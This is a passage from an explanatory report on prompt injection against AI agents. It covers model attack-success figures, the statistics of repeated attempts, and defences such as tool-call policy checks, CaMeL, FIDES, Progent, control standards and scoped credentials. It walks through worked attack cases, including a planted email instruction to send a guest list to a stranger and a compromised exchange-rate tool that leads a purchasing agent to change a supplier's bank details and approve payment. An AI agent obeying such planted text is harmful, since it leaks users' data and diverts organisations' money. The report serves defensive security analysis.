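Developers have since replaced most of the tested models. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and Anthropic released its current top models a year later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Press reports on developers' own documents give results for some of the models in between. The main ones are The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.8, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

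| Model | Test | What the figure counts | Attackers' success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | Success within 1, 10 and 100 tries | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an adaptive attack program | Single attempts, without and with extra safeguards | 7.03% and 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | Success within 15 tries | 5.5% | The Decoder |
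| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark | Success within 15 tries | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 test scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection tests | Attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

The rows measure different things, so only some of them can be compared. For example, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts in the competition and 4.7% on the benchmark, which used stronger attacks. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is a fairer comparison because both models were given the same test.

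Later figures show progress. In September 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside indirect-injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from the same month, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI's tests suggest that indirect attacks are still the main weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, so the indirect attacks in the table worked about 75 times as often. The September safety overview for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, reports a significant gain against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules, but that gain doesn't measure resistance to text planted by someone else.

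If the 129 browser scenarios were independent random samples of what an agent will meet, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. But they are not a random sample, because attackers will look for the cases that testers left out.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attack attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This chance first exceeds 50% at the 139th attempt and reaches about 63% after 200. Sending that many emails costs almost nothing, so even a 0.5% success rate may be a significant risk.

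Real attempts are not independent. In the benchmark results for Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding within ten tries and a 99% chance within 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Persistence still helped a great deal, but by 100 tries it helped much less than the formula predicts.

The main reason is that some targets are far harder than others. If nine out of ten agents are immune to an attacker's methods and attacks on the tenth succeed 5% of the time, the average success rate is still 0.5%. But 200 attempts on one randomly chosen agent have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because the attacker almost certainly breaks the weak agent and never breaks the others. Whenever the chance of success varies between targets, repeated attempts on one target are less likely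 to succeed than the average rate suggests.

The competition shows signs of the same pattern. If participants had spread their attempts on Opus 4.5 evenly over the 37 scenarios, each scenario would have faced about 324 attempts, and at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, about seven scenarios would have survived by chance. In fact, 24 survived, though participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the difference. An older experiment, described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* by NIST's centre CAISI, also fits. CAISI staff tried five malicious tasks on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude. Allowing 25 tries at each task instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every task had succeeded 57% of the time, 25 independent tries would have made success practically certain.

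Attackers also learn from failed attempts and share what works, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. A successful attack can usually be reused. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who has found such an attack can send it to a thousand companies, with a success rate closer to 50% than 0.5%. Defenders can respond by blocking a sender or updating a model, but only if they notice the attack, and the competition rewarded attacks that users would not notice.

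The formula is a useful warning against treating 0.5% as "safe", but it can't forecast how long a particular agent will operate before an attack succeeds. A company that wants that estimate needs to test its own agent with repeated attacks by people who can adapt their methods.

### Defences inside and around the model

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions. To teach it an instruction hierarchy, they give it examples in which text from a lower-priority role, such as a tool's output, conflicts with what the user or developer wants, and reward it for following the higher-priority role. Meta's SecAlign method uses pairs of answers to the same poisoned input, one following the user's instruction and one following the planted text, and trains the model to prefer the first. Attackers also succeeded against SecAlign-70B, Meta's entry among the 13 models in the competition.

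Other defences leave the model unchanged. A developer can put special markers around outside text or repeat the user's request after it. An injection classifier, usually a smaller model, can score incoming text and block anything that looks like an attack. Filters can also check what the agent is about to send. Developers can add all of these to an existing product without redesigning it, which largely explains their popularity.

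The most damaging evidence against published defences for jailbreaks and prompt injection comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposes an attack, observes how the defended system responds and uses that response to improve the next attempt. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers also ran a competition in which over 500 participants collectively beat every defence they were given.

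The earlier tests were flawed because they used fixed collections of known attacks. A defence can block every attack in such a collection by recognising features they share, and an attacker who knows this will write one without those features. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier in roughly this way. When CAISI tested the 2024 version of Claude, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the best attack its red team developed for that model worked 81% of the time. The team developed its attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the higher rate isn't merely the result of fitting the attacks to the test tasks.

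These figures may overstate the danger to a good commercial product. Researchers can query a defence thousands of times without having their accounts closed, and many of the 12 defences were prototypes protecting smaller models than the best ones now available. The newer results partly support this objection. The attack program that VentureBeat describes was also adaptive, but it succeeded against Opus 4.8 in only 7.03% of single attempts, and safeguards around the model cut that rate by about 70%. This is a great improvement on 90%, but about one attempt in 48 still succeeded with all the safeguards on.

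Filters block some legitimate text because it looks like an attack. For example, an accountant might correct an earlier email by writing "ignore my previous message and pay the attached invoice instead." If an agent reads 1,000 legitimate documents a day and a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of them, the agent loses about ten a day, and someone has to find and release them. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate documents. Training a model to disregard embedded instructions also interferes with legitimate work, because an agent sometimes needs to follow them.

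Using the most resistant model and turning on the filters is still worthwhile, since both make attacks rarer and harder. It remains unclear whether they justify giving an agent the whole dangerous combination. After some 6,000 attempts to break one AI assistant had failed, Willison (2026) accepted that developers' training seems to make injection much harder. He still advised against any system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Data theft is a good example of such damage, since the victim cannot undo the disclosure.

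### Taking away one of the three

The alternative is to accept that prompt injection will sometimes succeed and make sure the attacker gains little. This means using rules that the model can't change to cut off the agent's access to untrusted content, private data, or channels for sending data out. Each of these restrictions makes the agent less useful.

**Restricting outbound connections.** An outbound allow list names the sites, services or people the agent may contact, and ordinary code blocks everything else. To prevent data theft, the list has to cover deliberate messages as well as web addresses the agent opens, images the user's screen loads and previews a chat program fetches automatically. EchoLeak sent data out through an image, even though Copilot was only answering a question.

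The entries also have to be narrow enough. A list that allowed only GitHub would not have stopped the GitHub exploit, because the attacker collected the data on GitHub. A rule against writing to public repositories after reading private ones would have stopped it. If the office manager's agent may write only to the caterer, a stranger can't receive the guest list, but a dishonest caterer still can, because the rule doesn't limit what the message contains.

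An allow list interferes little with an agent's work when the agent always deals with the same few services, such as an internal database and one supplier's ordering system. It is much more restrictive in open-ended research, where the agent can't know in advance which sites it will need. Someone has to maintain the list, and private data could leak through each site they add. If staff can add a site whenever the agent asks for it, an attacker can get a site added by manipulating the agent into asking.

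A company can keep private data out of an agent's reach by having it browse in a separate session that isn't logged in to anything and has no access to files or mail. A malicious page can still affect the agent's answer, but the session contains no confidential data to steal. This separation matters more for agents than for people. Li and colleagues note that browsers isolate websites from each other on the assumption that a human decides when information should cross between them, and a browsing agent makes many of those decisions itself. For the GitHub case, Invariant proposed limiting each session to one repository, so that an agent that had read the public reports could no longer open private code.

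When one session reads untrusted content and another holds the private data, the user has to combine some of the results. An agent without access to the company's accounts can collect hotel prices but can't tell which ones fit the budget, and one that can't see the user's calendar can't book a suitable train. The user can safely copy a price or a date from the first session to the second. But if the first session passes on a long summary, the summary may include an attacker's instructions, and the separation no longer protects the data. Notes that an agent saves for later can also carry those instructions into a session with private data.

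**Allowing the agent only to read.** A read-only agent can search, summarise and draft, but it can't send messages, change files or make purchases. This prevents harmful actions that the trifecta doesn't cover, such as opening the garage door or deleting records. It is less effective against data theft, because opening a web address counts as reading but also sends information. To prevent this, a read-only mode has to block outside web requests or limit them to an allow list.

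Requiring a person to finish the agent's work may be reasonable for a mail assistant that drafts ten replies a day, but less so for an agent meant to handle a thousand routine orders. Anthropic told NIST that if a person has to approve every action, much of the efficiency disappears and the person might as well do the task directly. The agent can still mislead the user, who may act on a false summary even if the agent makes no tool calls.

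**Reading only trusted content.** The last option is to limit the agent to text from known people, for example by letting it open mail only from colleagues. This works well for an agent that queries a company's own sales figures, but it rules out much of what people want from agents, including customer service and almost all use of the web. It also fails if a colleague forwards an attacker's email or an attacker takes over a colleague's account.

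These measures suit some jobs far better than others. The web researcher rarely needs private files, and the agent that reads sales figures rarely needs strangers' mail. But the catering agent can't answer the caterer without reading the email, opening the guest list and sending a reply, so removing any of the three would make it useless. Its replies could still be limited to a head count and a list of allergies. Ordinary code can enforce that limit only if developers design the agent so that a stranger's email can supply information for the task without controlling what the agent does next.

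## Enforcing rules outside the model

Deterministic enforcement puts rules in ordinary code that injected text can't change. Wallsten and Oh Lam count it among the requests that commenters to NIST made most often. They also cite the consulting firm BCG, which argued that security now depends less on what a model can generate than on what the system lets it execute.

### Checking each tool call

The simplest version is a policy check, a piece of ordinary code that every tool call has to pass before it runs. The harness tells the check which agent is calling, which tool it wants, what arguments the model has filled in and, if the system records this, where the data in those arguments came from. The check compares these facts with its rules and either allows the call or refuses it. For the agent in the catering example, one rule might be:

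```
send_email(caller, recipient, body, sources):
    refuse if caller is not the office agent
    refuse if recipient is not in approved_contacts
    refuse if sources include the payroll folder
    otherwise allow
```

Suppose the caterer's email contains a planted instruction to send the whole guest list to another address, and the agent follows it. The agent then makes two calls.

1. It asks to send "42 guests, two with nut allergies" to the caterer. The sources are the caterer's email and the guest list. The caller is right, the caterer is an approved contact and nothing came from the payroll folder, so the email goes out.
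2. It asks to send the guest list to the stranger's address. The call passes the first test and fails the second, so the check refuses it.

The system also needs a way to respond when it refuses a call. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message to the model. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so that the agent can finish the legitimate part of its work. Progent blocks any call that no rule covers, and any call that one rule permits but another forbids.

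Other checks of this kind cap the number of payments or file deletions in a given period, or test whether an argument has the expected format. Li and colleagues say that deterministic controls, including lists of permitted tools, are the most mature defence for agents and that companies already use them widely.

The third test in the example is hard to apply because the model writes the email after reading everything in its context window, and nothing in the finished text shows which words came from which file. A cautious system has to treat the email as drawing on all of them, so once the agent has opened a payroll file, it can't email anyone for the rest of the session. Once the agent has read the caterer's email, the system also can't tell whether the agent's next decision reflects the manager's wishes or the caterer's. Stronger designs avoid this problem by limiting what the model that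 makes the decisions can read.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

These designs make agents less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses patterns that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, from a paper by 11 researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere.

One way to enforce rules outside the model is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything from outside. For example, a model can plan from a manager's request alone to find a caterer's email, open the guest list, count the guests and reply with the number. The harness runs only those steps, so an instruction in the email can't add another. But a model still has to read the email and write the reply, and planted text can influence what it writes.

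In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and calls the tools but never sees outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as "email-summary-1", and the privileged model can have the answer displayed or passed on without seeing it.

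This protects the choice of steps but not the information that passes through them. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model can't read the address, so it follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

The remedy is to track where each value came from, so that a rule can treat an address from the meeting notes differently from one in the user's contacts. Computer scientists have studied this technique, called information-flow control, since the 1970s.

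### CaMeL on one email task

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, combines all three ideas. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) shows how the system would handle a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
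2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it in a variable called *email*. It records that the contents are untrusted. The privileged model doesn't see them.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores this as *address*. Because *address* came from *email*, it is untrusted too.
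4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the rule for the mail tool, which allows only trusted recipients. If the user's policies list the address as a known contact, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the instruction has no effect, because the quarantined model has no tools and the program has no step for forwarding. The attacker can still get a false address into the third step, but the rule in the fourth step catches it unless the address is on the trusted list.

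The catering task shows a drawback of this protection. A program written before anyone has read the caterer's email would send the guest count but not answer the caterer's question about allergies. The privileged model could include a step for allergies, but only if it anticipated the question.

### How FIDES and Progent differ

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time and lets the planning model see some results along the way. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. Data drawn from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. For example, if Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both.

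FIDES can apply two rules before a tool call. The first allows consequential actions only from a trusted context, and the second allows a message to go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it. A policy can require either or both. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planning model can open the variable, but doing so makes the model's context untrusted, and the first rule then blocks any further consequential actions.

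The planning model can also query a quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether any of the last three emails contains a meeting request. The answer carries only one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can allow the agent to act on it. An attacker can still cause a false "yes", and if the agent then creates a calendar entry, its time and participants come from the same untrusted emails.

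Progent lets the agent's model read everything and restricts only its tool calls. A language model reads the user's task, lists the calls the task requires, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For example, if the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, the initial list of calls allows only a search for that email. One item on the to-do list is to post a summary of recent mail on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the language model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages.

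Progent then uses a logic solver to compare the old rules with the new ones. A change that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, while one that allows any new call needs approval. In tests, only 6% of changes needed it. An injected instruction may manipulate the model that writes the rules, but it can't widen them without approval. Progent is easy to add to an existing agent because it sits between the agent and its tools. Its main weakness compared with CaMeL and FIDES is that it doesn't track where data came from, so if the rules let the agent send Alice a message with any content, an attacker can influence that content.

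### Attack success and lost tasks

Researchers have tested all three systems on AgentDojo or versions of it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this benchmark as a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, with over 900 test cases that each pair an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. Ordinary code then checks, for example, whether the agent moved any money.

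The CaMeL figures below come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which reran the system with five models. One of the researchers also worked on the original CaMeL paper, so this is not a fully independent replication. They measured attacks on a version of AgentDojo that splits each job among several agents, and measured how many tasks were lost on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for managing industrial equipment. The last row is for Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planning model is given the rules and tries to account for them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested it on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents.

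| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Multi-agent AgentDojo, average of five models | 12.9% and 0.2% of 949 test cases per model | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed on AssetOpsBench |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 and 0 attacks | Completion fell from 84% to 50% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% of test cases | Little change |
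| Progent | ASB, a second injection benchmark, GPT-4o | 70.3% and 3.9% of test cases | Little change |
| Prudentia | WASP, four OpenAI models | 14.6–61.1% and 0% of test cases | Completion rose in seven of eight comparisons |

The rows don't rank the systems, because they use different models and attacks. The zeros also mean something different from the other figures. The attacks were fixed texts, which usually make a defence look better than it is, but rewording an attack wouldn't get it past FIDES if the labels and rules are right. The few attacks that beat CaMeL worked because one agent passed outside text to another as an instruction, which is a weakness of systems with several agents. Progent's low rates are less certain because a language model wrote most of its rules. However, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposal to widen the rules, to imitate a careless user. When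 a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo.

The lost tasks are a serious drawback. The FIDES figures are averages over AgentDojo's four settings, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A simple agent under the same rules, with no way to hide untrusted data, completed only 42% of tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than the simple agent's. Stronger models also lost fewer tasks under CaMeL, with an average drop of 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues enforced only the fixed plan, but not rules such as the one about trusted recipients, which could have blocked more tasks.

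Kolluri and colleagues object to comparing defenses with an undefended agent that acts freely, because many agents in practice ask for approval before consequential actions. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could complete without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a simple agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. This is the right comparison for a company that would otherwise require approvals, but an agent that a company already lets act alone would complete fewer tasks with either system.

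Fixed plans are harder to use when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for screens it hasn't seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this work. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Leading models retained at most 57% of their performance in the adapted system, although some smaller models improved.

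### Where the rules fall short

Someone has to write the rules, which can be difficult even for experts. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for cloud permissions, and he worries about any design that expects ordinary users to think about policies. Li and colleagues warn that very detailed permissions may look safer but are hard to write, verify and maintain. They suggest starting with permissions for whole job roles, as companies do for employees, and adding limits on total risk.

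Having a language model write the rules saves work but gives attackers another target. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious tool result could lead Progent to loosen its own restrictions. Progent's approval step prevents this only if the approver rejects the change.

Someone also has to label the data as trusted or untrusted. Costa and colleagues treated a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. That was reasonable for an experiment, but a company doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. If it wrongly labels a customer comment as trusted, FIDES will let the agent act on whatever the comment contains.

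The enforcement code can also have flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when untrusted data determined which branch of the program set it.

**Some plans depend on what the agent reads.** Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks this way, including over 40% of those in banking and Slack. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, FIDES blocks the payment once the agent has read the file. The rule is working as intended, since the origin of the instructions looks the same whether the bill is genuine or forged.

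Prudentia lets the user vouch for a document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the agent will then also trust any malicious instruction the user overlooked in the email.

A planner can prepare several branches and let the data determine which one runs, but an attacker can exploit this. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The approved plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site without deviating from the plan. A rule for the click tool can't easily prevent this, because the same kind of click may close a notice or delete a file.

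Fixed plans also cause errors even when there is no attacker. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar instead. The agent directing it sometimes carried on with the wrong data because its program had no step for checking it.

**People can act on harmful text.** Costa and colleagues treat the agent's reply to its user as inconsequential, and Progent doesn't cover attacks on text output either. A planted instruction could therefore lead either system to falsely tell the user that a supplier has changed its bank account. Showing the user that the claim came from an outside email would help, but the user would still have to notice the warning and judge it.

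**Calls that are each permitted can together cause harm.** A rule that allows payments of up to $500 also allows 20 payments of $499. To prevent this, the check has to track earlier calls and limit their total. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could be extended to evaluate whole sequences, but the policies they tested apply only to the latest action.

An agent's actions can also reveal a secret without copying any of it. If an agent contacts an outside lawyer only when a confidential file mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees the message can guess that the file mentions one. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks, because doing so would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

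### The case for relying more on the model

These drawbacks are harder to justify when models resist attacks well on their own. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5% of them. CaMeL therefore had almost no attacks left to prevent, but it still reduced the number of ordinary tasks these models completed on AssetOpsBench. A robust model also doesn't need anyone to label data or write rules, and it may refuse to pass on a false claim about a supplier's bank account, which a check on tool calls would miss.

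The main reply is that these were fixed attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as general immunity, and human attackers who could adapt their methods beat every model in Gray Swan's competition. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. This argument is strong when an agent can empty a bank account, but weaker when the agent's worst mistake is easy to reverse.

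Robust models and external rules also work well together. Adding Progent reduced attackers' success rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta's SecAlign-70B. Ordinary task completion fell only slightly, if at all. Stronger models seem to lose less task performance under CaMeL, so better models may make strict enforcement more practical.

The evidence supports simple limits on recipients, payments and deletions for nearly every agent that can take these actions, because the limits have few drawbacks and work however an attack is worded. CaMeL or FIDES makes the most sense when the work is predictable and a single successful attack would do great damage. Neither offers a solution without significant drawbacks for jobs that depend on following outside instructions.

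### Use in products and the Agent Control Standard

Simple checks are common in products. GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor can read files on its own but has to ask before using most other tools, according to Kolluri and colleagues. There is much less evidence that the stronger designs work in daily use, since the results for CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia come from simulated tasks. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to several real agent frameworks, including LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, but the tasks and attacks still came from AgentDojo.

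One obstacle is that every framework has its own places for adding checks. Microsoft observes that companies end up with rules scattered across system prompts, application code and separate policy programs. General-purpose policy programs can give deterministic answers, but they don't specify when an agent should consult them or what information it should send them.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to solve this problem. It defines how an agent platform exposes "hooks", points at which outside software can inspect or block the agent's actions, and how safety policies can use them. A company could then write a rule once and apply it on several platforms. The ACS project's GitHub page lists three parts: communication between the "Observed Agent" and a "Guardian Agent", a way to record events, and an inventory of the agent's components.

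Pillar Security, which contributed to the standard, says a simple product needs to implement only a small core. More demanding products can add optional layers, including one that tracks where data came from, as CaMeL and FIDES do. According to the launch announcement, 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, the specification is open source and no company controls it. One of the standard's creators is the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents.

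The standard gives a company a place to apply a rule, but the company still has to choose the right rule. The result is deterministic only if the guardian applies fixed rules. If the guardian uses a language model to check whether a call looks safe, injected text may mislead that model too.

Microsoft has a separate project with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification. According to the Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the agent's software sends a description of the current situation to a policy program, which returns a verdict that the software enforces. If the policy program fails, the action is blocked. The policy program keeps no memory between requests, so it can stop the 20 payments of $499 only if the software includes the earlier payments in each description.

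Both projects can control only the actions that pass through their checkpoints. When Progent runs as a separate program between an agent and its outside tools, it can't monitor or control calls to tools built into the agent. If the office manager's agent can run commands on a computer that stores the manager's mail password, it may be able to send an email without calling the mail tool, which would bypass the rule about approved contacts.

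## Agents with more access than the task needs

Limits on an agent's credentials are harder to bypass than checks on its tool calls, because the service enforces them. If an agent's mail token only allows reading, the mail service will reject any request to send a message, whether it comes from the mail tool or from a script the agent has written.

An agent's access limits the harm it can do, whether a planted instruction has misled it or it has misread its task. This is largely why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call privilege a key concern. An agent can exceed that limit, but only if something else also goes wrong. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that even a tightly restricted agent may gain more access by exploiting a flaw in other software or finding a forgotten credential.

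The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already use agents for tasks well outside those limits.

### How agents end up with too much access

The simplest way for an agent to end up with too much access is to be granted it at setup. The agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Broad access is tempting because a missing permission can stop the agent's work, and nobody knows in advance which permissions it will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) leave open the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. Haste makes the problem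 worse. A working group at the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, reports in *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) that companies give their identity teams days rather than months to connect an agent to internal systems.

People also lend agents their own credentials, which the Foundation's group considers the most pressing threat. Its members report that AI assistants at private equity firms log in to email and document systems as one of the partners to research acquisitions, and that agents at insurers decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The agent has all the access that the person has built up over the years, and the logs attribute its actions to that person. An agent running under someone's account on their computer may get the same access without anyone deciding to grant it, because it can use local files,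 saved passwords and open browser sessions.

Static API keys are another source of excess access. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to use an online service. It works for anyone who has it and usually gives access to the whole service. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent may find them. If five agents share a key, the service can't distinguish their requests, and the owner can't cancel one agent's access without cancelling access for all five. But companies can't always avoid keys. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation pointed out that most model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required them for direct access to their models.

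Access also spreads when one agent hands part of a job to another and passes on its access token. If the token gives access to both the mail system and the accounts, the second agent can use both, even if it only needs to send a message. Agents that collect tokens this way can end up with more access than any one person in the company should have. The remedy is to exchange the token at each handoff for one that grants less access.

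### The purchasing agent, step by step

In the agencies' example, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviewed these permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and other agents have come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker then compromises a minor tool. The agencies don't specify which one, but it could be a tool that looks up exchange rates.

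1. The attacker takes over the exchange-rate tool. The tool has no access to anything valuable, but its results go into the agent's context window. The attacker gains a way to send text to the agent.
2. The tool returns a result that includes a false notice of a supplier's new bank details. The agent updates the contract. The attacker has now gained the ability to edit contracts.
3. The supplier's next invoice arrives, and the agent approves it. The attacker gains the money, which goes to the new account.
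4. Following another planted request, the agent tells the supplier that payment will be late. The attacker gains time, because the supplier doesn't complain.
5. An accounting agent accepts the approval and marks the invoice as settled. The attacker gains influence over a system that the purchasing agent can't open itself.
6. The logs show the purchasing agent approving purchases, which is its job. No alarm goes off, so the attacker gains the chance to do it again.

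The purchasing agent is a confused deputy. The contract system would have rejected a direct request from the attacker to change the bank details, because the attacker has no account there. But the agent has an account with permission to change contracts. The system checks only whether the agent has that permission, not on whose behalf it is acting, just as the system in Hardy's story checked only whether the compiler could write to the billing file.

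Now suppose the company issues a separate credential for each purchase. For a $4,000 order of office chairs, the credential lets the agent read the supplier's contract, write to the supplier, and approve one payment of up to $4,000 to the account on file. It expires after ten minutes. Every service also sends each request to a central policy program, which compares the request with the order.

| What the attacker tries | Result | Reason |
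|---|---|---|
| Take over the exchange-rate tool | Succeeds | Limits on the agent don't protect the tool |
| Send the agent a planted request | Succeeds | The agent still reads the tool's results |
| Change the supplier's bank details | Fails | The credential allows reading the contract but not editing it |
| Send the payment to another account | Fails | The finance system pays only the account on file |
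| Mislead the supplier by email | May succeed | The agent needs to write to this supplier |
| Have the agent pay for chairs that never arrived | May succeed, up to $4,000 | The payment matches the order |
| Copy the credential and use it the next day | Fails | The credential has expired |
| Use the agent's approval to persuade other agents | Fails | Their services check the order for themselves |

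The narrow scope prevents most of the damage. The ten-minute limit stops someone from using a copied credential later, but it doesn't stop an attack during the purchase, while the credential is still valid. The fresh check helps only if it examines the particular purchase. If the policy program checks only whether the purchasing agent may approve payments, it will allow every payment, and the agent will still be a confused deputy. The checks also give the company a warning, since a refused attempt to edit a contract during a chair order is an obvious thing to investigate.

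With these limits, a person has to record genuine changes of bank details for the agent, and somebody has to work out what access each kind of purchase requires. This is manageable when orders are similar but difficult if the agent's task is to renegotiate with every supplier. The agencies also advise requiring a person's approval before an agent takes a high-impact action.

### Permissions that have gone stale

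A permission can also be right when the system first checks it and wrong later. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent sorts customers' support tickets and looks up their accounts with internal tools. The company adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without carefully reviewing its privileges, and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on the stored result of the start-up permission check, so the attacker can use sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The company has also failed to separate this agent from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them.

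Suppose the system approves the component at nine on Monday, an attacker breaks in at ten, and the company withdraws the component's access at noon. If the agent restarts once a week, the stored approval remains valid for almost seven more days. If the system instead checks every request, the attacker's first request after noon fails.

A fresh check might not have helped between ten and noon, because the component was still on the approved list. To stop the attacker then, the rule has to depend on more than who is asking. For example, it could allow changes to a customer's account only while that customer has an open ticket about it. The attacker could then change a few accounts, but not the whole customer base.

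Checking every request also makes the agent depend on the policy program. A slow program slows the agent, and if the program fails, a system that blocks unchecked requests has to stop too. A company could reuse each answer for a minute, which would reduce the load and keep any outdated approval from lasting longer than that. It might still require a new check for refunds and other actions that are hard to reverse.

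### The Vercel breach

In April 2026, a breach at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, showed how much one broad grant of access can expose. The grant used OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users approve an app's access to their accounts. The app receives a token instead of the user's password.

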